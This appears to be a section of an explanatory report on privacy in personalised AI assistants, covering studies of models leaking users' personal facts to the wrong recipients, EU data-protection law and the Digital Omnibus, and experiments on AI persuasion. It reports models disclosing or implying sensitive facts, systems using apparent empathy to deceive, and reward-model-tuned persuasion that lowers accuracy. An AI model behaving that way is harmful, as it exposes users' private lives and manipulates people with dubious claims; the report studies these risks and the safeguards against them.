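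Companies can also use conversations for training and advertising. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train models on their chats, and said it would keep the chats of those who agreed for up to five years. In October 2025 Meta announced that from December it would use conversations with its AI to personalise adverts, leaving out subjects such as religion, politics and health. A conversation about whether to take a promotion falls outside those subjects, but an advertiser could learn a good deal from it about the parent's worries.

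### Facts that reach the wrong person

An assistant can pass on a fact to someone who shouldn't have it, even if nobody steals or sells the record. Researchers usually judge such cases by *contextual integrity*, Helen Nissenbaum's theory that information should flow according to the norms of the setting in which a person shared it. For example, the parent's solicitor needs to know about the custody hearing, but the parent's new manager doesn't.

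Assistants are prone to this mistake partly because of how they load memories. According to Pulipaka and colleagues, system prompts extracted from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini suggest that these assistants usually add the same set of memories at the start of every conversation. The model's context would therefore include the custody hearing when the parent asked for help with an email to the manager.

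In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested models in this position. They invented ten people with an average of 147 personal facts each, and had models write messages for them to recipients such as landlords, doctors and loan officers. In a single task, GPT-5 revealed hardly anything it shouldn't have. But after 40 tasks it had disclosed 9.6 per cent of the facts to at least one wrong recipient, and this rose to 25.1 per cent when it attempted each task five times. The worst model, Qwen-3 32B, reached 69 per cent. GPT-4o disclosed 14.8 per cent, less than GPT-5's 25.1 per cent, but it also passed on only 44 per cent of the facts that recipients needed.

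GPT-5 also labelled which facts were appropriate for which recipients, which may have raised its own score. The researchers kept only cases where the model gave the same answer from three different attitudes to privacy. Models mostly chose the relevant subject but shared too much about it. When writing to a financial aid office, for example, GPT-5 included most of the necessary financial details but also some that the office didn't need.

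Newer models are much better at not stating a sensitive fact about a user, but their replies can still reveal it. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gave five models memories that pointed to one such fact, such as diabetes, a religion or money trouble. The models then answered routine requests, such as one from a travel coordinator booking a hotel. The coordinator can infer diabetes from a reply that asks for a low-sugar breakfast and a fridge for medical supplies, even if the reply never mentions it. Another model read each reply and made three guesses at the sensitive fact. The result is the rate of correct guesses minus the rate when the memory contained no such fact.

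| Model | Stated the fact: ordinary prompt | Stated the fact: privacy prompt | Recipient could infer it: ordinary prompt | Recipient could infer it: privacy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 10.3% | 0.0% | 40.8% | 25.2% |
| Sonnet-5.5 | 5.1% | 0.9% | 26.1% | 16.2% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 34.0% | 2.9% | 55.7% | 27.4% |
| Muse-Spark-1.3 | 55.2% | 14.7% | 61.3% | 37.4% |

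In these figures, a case counts as a leak if any of five replies revealed the sensitive fact, so someone who received a single reply would learn it less often. A real hotel clerk may also be less likely to try to infer the fact than a model instructed to guess it. But none of the requests required the fact, so nearly all of this leakage was avoidable.

With the privacy prompt, models still met all of the user's relevant requirements at least 90 per cent of the time, and no model's rate fell by more than 2.3 points. Mireshghallah and colleagues had found that such prompts made models share either everything or nothing, so this looks like progress, although the two tests also differ in other ways. Protecting a secret is harder when the details that help the user also reveal it, as they often do. An assistant that knows about the parent's custody arrangement might ask the new manager for every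 other Friday off, and the manager could guess the reason.

### What European law protects

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their preferences, interests or behaviour. A system that scores the parent's values or predicts their choices is profiling the parent. A company needs a legal basis for this, such as consent.

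Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for "special categories" of data, which include data revealing political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, and data about health or sexual orientation. A company can process such data only if it meets an extra condition, and for a personalised assistant the obvious one is the user's explicit consent.

Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, points out that "revealing" is hard to apply when a few ordinary data points can be enough to infer something sensitive. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the term broadly in case C-184/20, decided in August 2022. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the heads of some publicly funded bodies to declare their interests online, including their partner's name. The court held that publishing a partner's name counts as processing special-category data because it can indirectly reveal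 a person's sexual orientation.

Under this ruling, if an assistant concludes from the parent's questions about schools and taxes that they vote conservative, that conclusion has special protection even though the parent never mentioned politics. It is less clear how the ruling applies to a score on Schwartz's questionnaire, because a partner's name is strong evidence of sexual orientation, whereas a high score for tradition only makes it somewhat more likely that someone is religious. A careful company would ask for explicit consent anyway.

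By law, the parent can also ask the company to show, correct or erase their data, including conclusions it has drawn about them. The right to take data to another service is narrower and covers only what the parent provided. Regulators interpret this to include the parent's activity but not the inferences a company draws from it. Questionnaire answers and ratings would therefore qualify, but an inferred text profile or an embedding probably would not. Google's import tool partly fills this gap for text profiles.

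### A change that the EU nearly made

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. A leaked draft would have limited special protection to data that "directly reveal" a sensitive trait. Gibson Dunn's *EU Digital Omnibus Package* explains that traits a company had deduced through profiling would no longer have qualified automatically. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, a statement such as "I am Muslim" would still have been protected, but a visit to a political website would not. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025) gave the example of a courier company that sees from a work phone that an employee visits a health clinic at lunchtime. Under the draft, the company could have stored its guess about the employee's health and used it in promotion decisions.

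The Commission dropped this change before it published the proposal. Anu Talus, who chairs the European Data Protection Board, said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*). But according to Mondaq, the published version added new conditions under which companies may process special-category data. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that one of these conditions would let sensitive data stay in an AI system where removing them would take disproportionate effort. It argues that this weakens protection for both explicit and inferred data.

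EU member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that they kept the existing definition of personal data and would allow companies to train AI on sensitive data under new safeguards. The privacy campaigners at noyb are alarmed because, they argue in *AI*, the text would presume that companies have a "legitimate interest" in using personal data for AI and so no longer need to ask for consent. People could still object in specific cases, but noyb points out that they already have that right.

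None of this is law yet, so the court's broad reading still stands. As of late October, the European Parliament had yet to agree its position, which it had to do before negotiations between the institutions could start. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still listed the GDPR changes as planned. But if noyb is right about the text, the parent could lose the chance to refuse before a company trains on their chats, and would have to object afterwards.

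### Does a profile make a message more persuasive?

An assistant can use the same profile to tailor advice or a sales pitch to a parent. If it says "Take the promotion, for the children", that might be honest advice, or the assistant's developer might earn a fee for each person it recruits. Yun and colleagues warn of "weaponized empathy", in which a system uses its apparent understanding of someone to deceive or misdirect them.

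The largest test so far found that personalising adds very little to persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain. Most participants talked to one of 19 models instructed to change their mind on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100 before and after. Some models also received the participant's initial opinion and their explanation of it. In other versions, the researchers trained the persuading model, or a reward model that chose its replies, on the same kind of information plus nine personal details, including age, gender and party.

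| Change | Extra persuasion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Personalising, average of all methods | 0.43 |
| Training a model with ten times the computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies with a reward model for persuasion (open models) | 2.32 |
| Holding a conversation instead of showing a written message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 |

The effect of personalising is unlikely to be chance (95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), but it did not exceed one point with any method. Models instructed only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points, and personal information added about a twentieth to that. Another strategy, moral reframing, presents an argument in terms of moral values the listener is likely to hold. It was the closest thing in the study to using a value profile, and it persuaded people less than the basic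 instruction did.

The reward model is more worrying. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it much as developers train one for RLHF, but to predict changes of opinion instead of what people like. At each turn, it picked the reply it predicted would change opinion most from at least twelve candidates. A company could therefore use preference learning to build a persuasive assistant without keeping a profile of anyone. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the original change in opinion.

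Other studies are more favourable to personalising as a means of persuasion. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes the role of personalisation as decisive, citing an experiment by Salvi and colleagues (2025) in which it raised the odds of persuasion by 81.2 per cent. That would take a 50 per cent success rate to 64 per cent. But the experiment appears to have compared a personalised model with human debaters. If so, the figure combines the effect of using personal information with the effect of replacing a person with a machine, and it can't show how much the profile contributed.

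Evidence on whether personalised appeals raise more money is also mixed. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that they raised more in donations than general appeals in one study but not in the other. In both studies, appeals written for a different kind of person than the recipient did worse than general ones, which suggests that using an inaccurate profile can be less persuasive than using none.

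These results cast doubt on whether a profile makes a persuader much more effective within one conversation, perhaps because the conversation itself supplies the information a profile would. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study exchanged an average of seven turns with the model, so even a model with no profile could respond to their objections. A profile might matter more in a single advert, where the reader can't reply.

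The experiments also assigned issues to people at random, whereas a company or campaign can choose whom to approach, when and about what. A firm that sells school-fee loans might gain far more from knowing that the parent has just missed a third bedtime in a week than from rewording its message for them. The studies did not test an assistant that someone has trusted with personal decisions for a year, either. The small average effect is therefore good evidence about tailored arguments, but much weaker evidence about selective targeting or long-term reliance on an assistant.

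### Which safeguards would help

Storing the profile on the user's device would protect it if somebody broke into the company's systems. But the leading assistants run on the company's computers, so the device would have to send the relevant part of the profile with each question. In Poole and Jahanbakhsh's system, that could be as little as two values to emphasise and two to play down. Even so, the company would learn from a single question about the promotion that the parent puts caring and achievement above security and wealth, and over a year of questions it would learn most of the profile. The protection is much stronger if the model also runs on the device. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's main tests used a model small enough for a good laptop, but it would give the parent weaker advice than a leading model could.

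Sorensen and colleagues suggest giving each group of similar users one shared profile, partly for privacy. With eight groups of equal size, someone who stole the record would learn only which eighth of the users the parent belonged to. But group membership can itself be sensitive. If the groups largely separate conservatives from liberals, as they did on the opinion survey, the group label could reveal a political opinion under the court's reasoning. The system also has to see a person's ratings before it can choose a group. It could do this on the device and then discard the ratings, which would combine the advantages of on-device processing and shared profiles.

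People seem to care about measures like these. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) cites a study of 300 ChatGPT users by Tran and colleagues, in which people's judgements of whether a use of their data was appropriate depended more on safeguards such as anonymisation than on how trustworthy the recipient was. But a detailed chat can identify someone even without their name. The parent's employer, job offer and custody dates would probably be enough.

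Another option is to change what the user sends. Dash and colleagues trained models to warn people when a message might lead to a sensitive memory and to suggest a different wording. Over 94 per cent of the reworded messages no longer tied the sensitive information to the user, while keeping a similar meaning. This works well for a question about the side effects of a medicine, which the parent could ask in general terms, but badly for personal advice, because a question about "someone with two children" gets an answer that isn't specific to the parent.

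If a reply carried a notice that it was tailored, the parent would know that another user might get different advice. The notice would have to be specific, for example "this answer gives more weight to family because of your profile", because users would soon stop reading a general label on every reply. Notices would also not address much of the danger that Hackenburg and colleagues found. A model that persuades with many dubious claims needs no personal information, so its messages would carry no notice. Checking the facts and disclosing who pays for a recommendation would do more to counter that kind of persuasion.

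Consent gives the parent the most direct control if it covers one purpose at a time. The GDPR requires consent to be specific and as easy to withdraw as to give. It also lets people refuse the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling for that purpose. So the parent could let an assistant use "caring comes first" to weigh up a job offer but forbid its use in adverts. Withdrawal works best for questionnaire scores and text profiles, which a company can delete. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, and a model that has learned from the parent's ratings may keep what it learned unless the developer retrains it.
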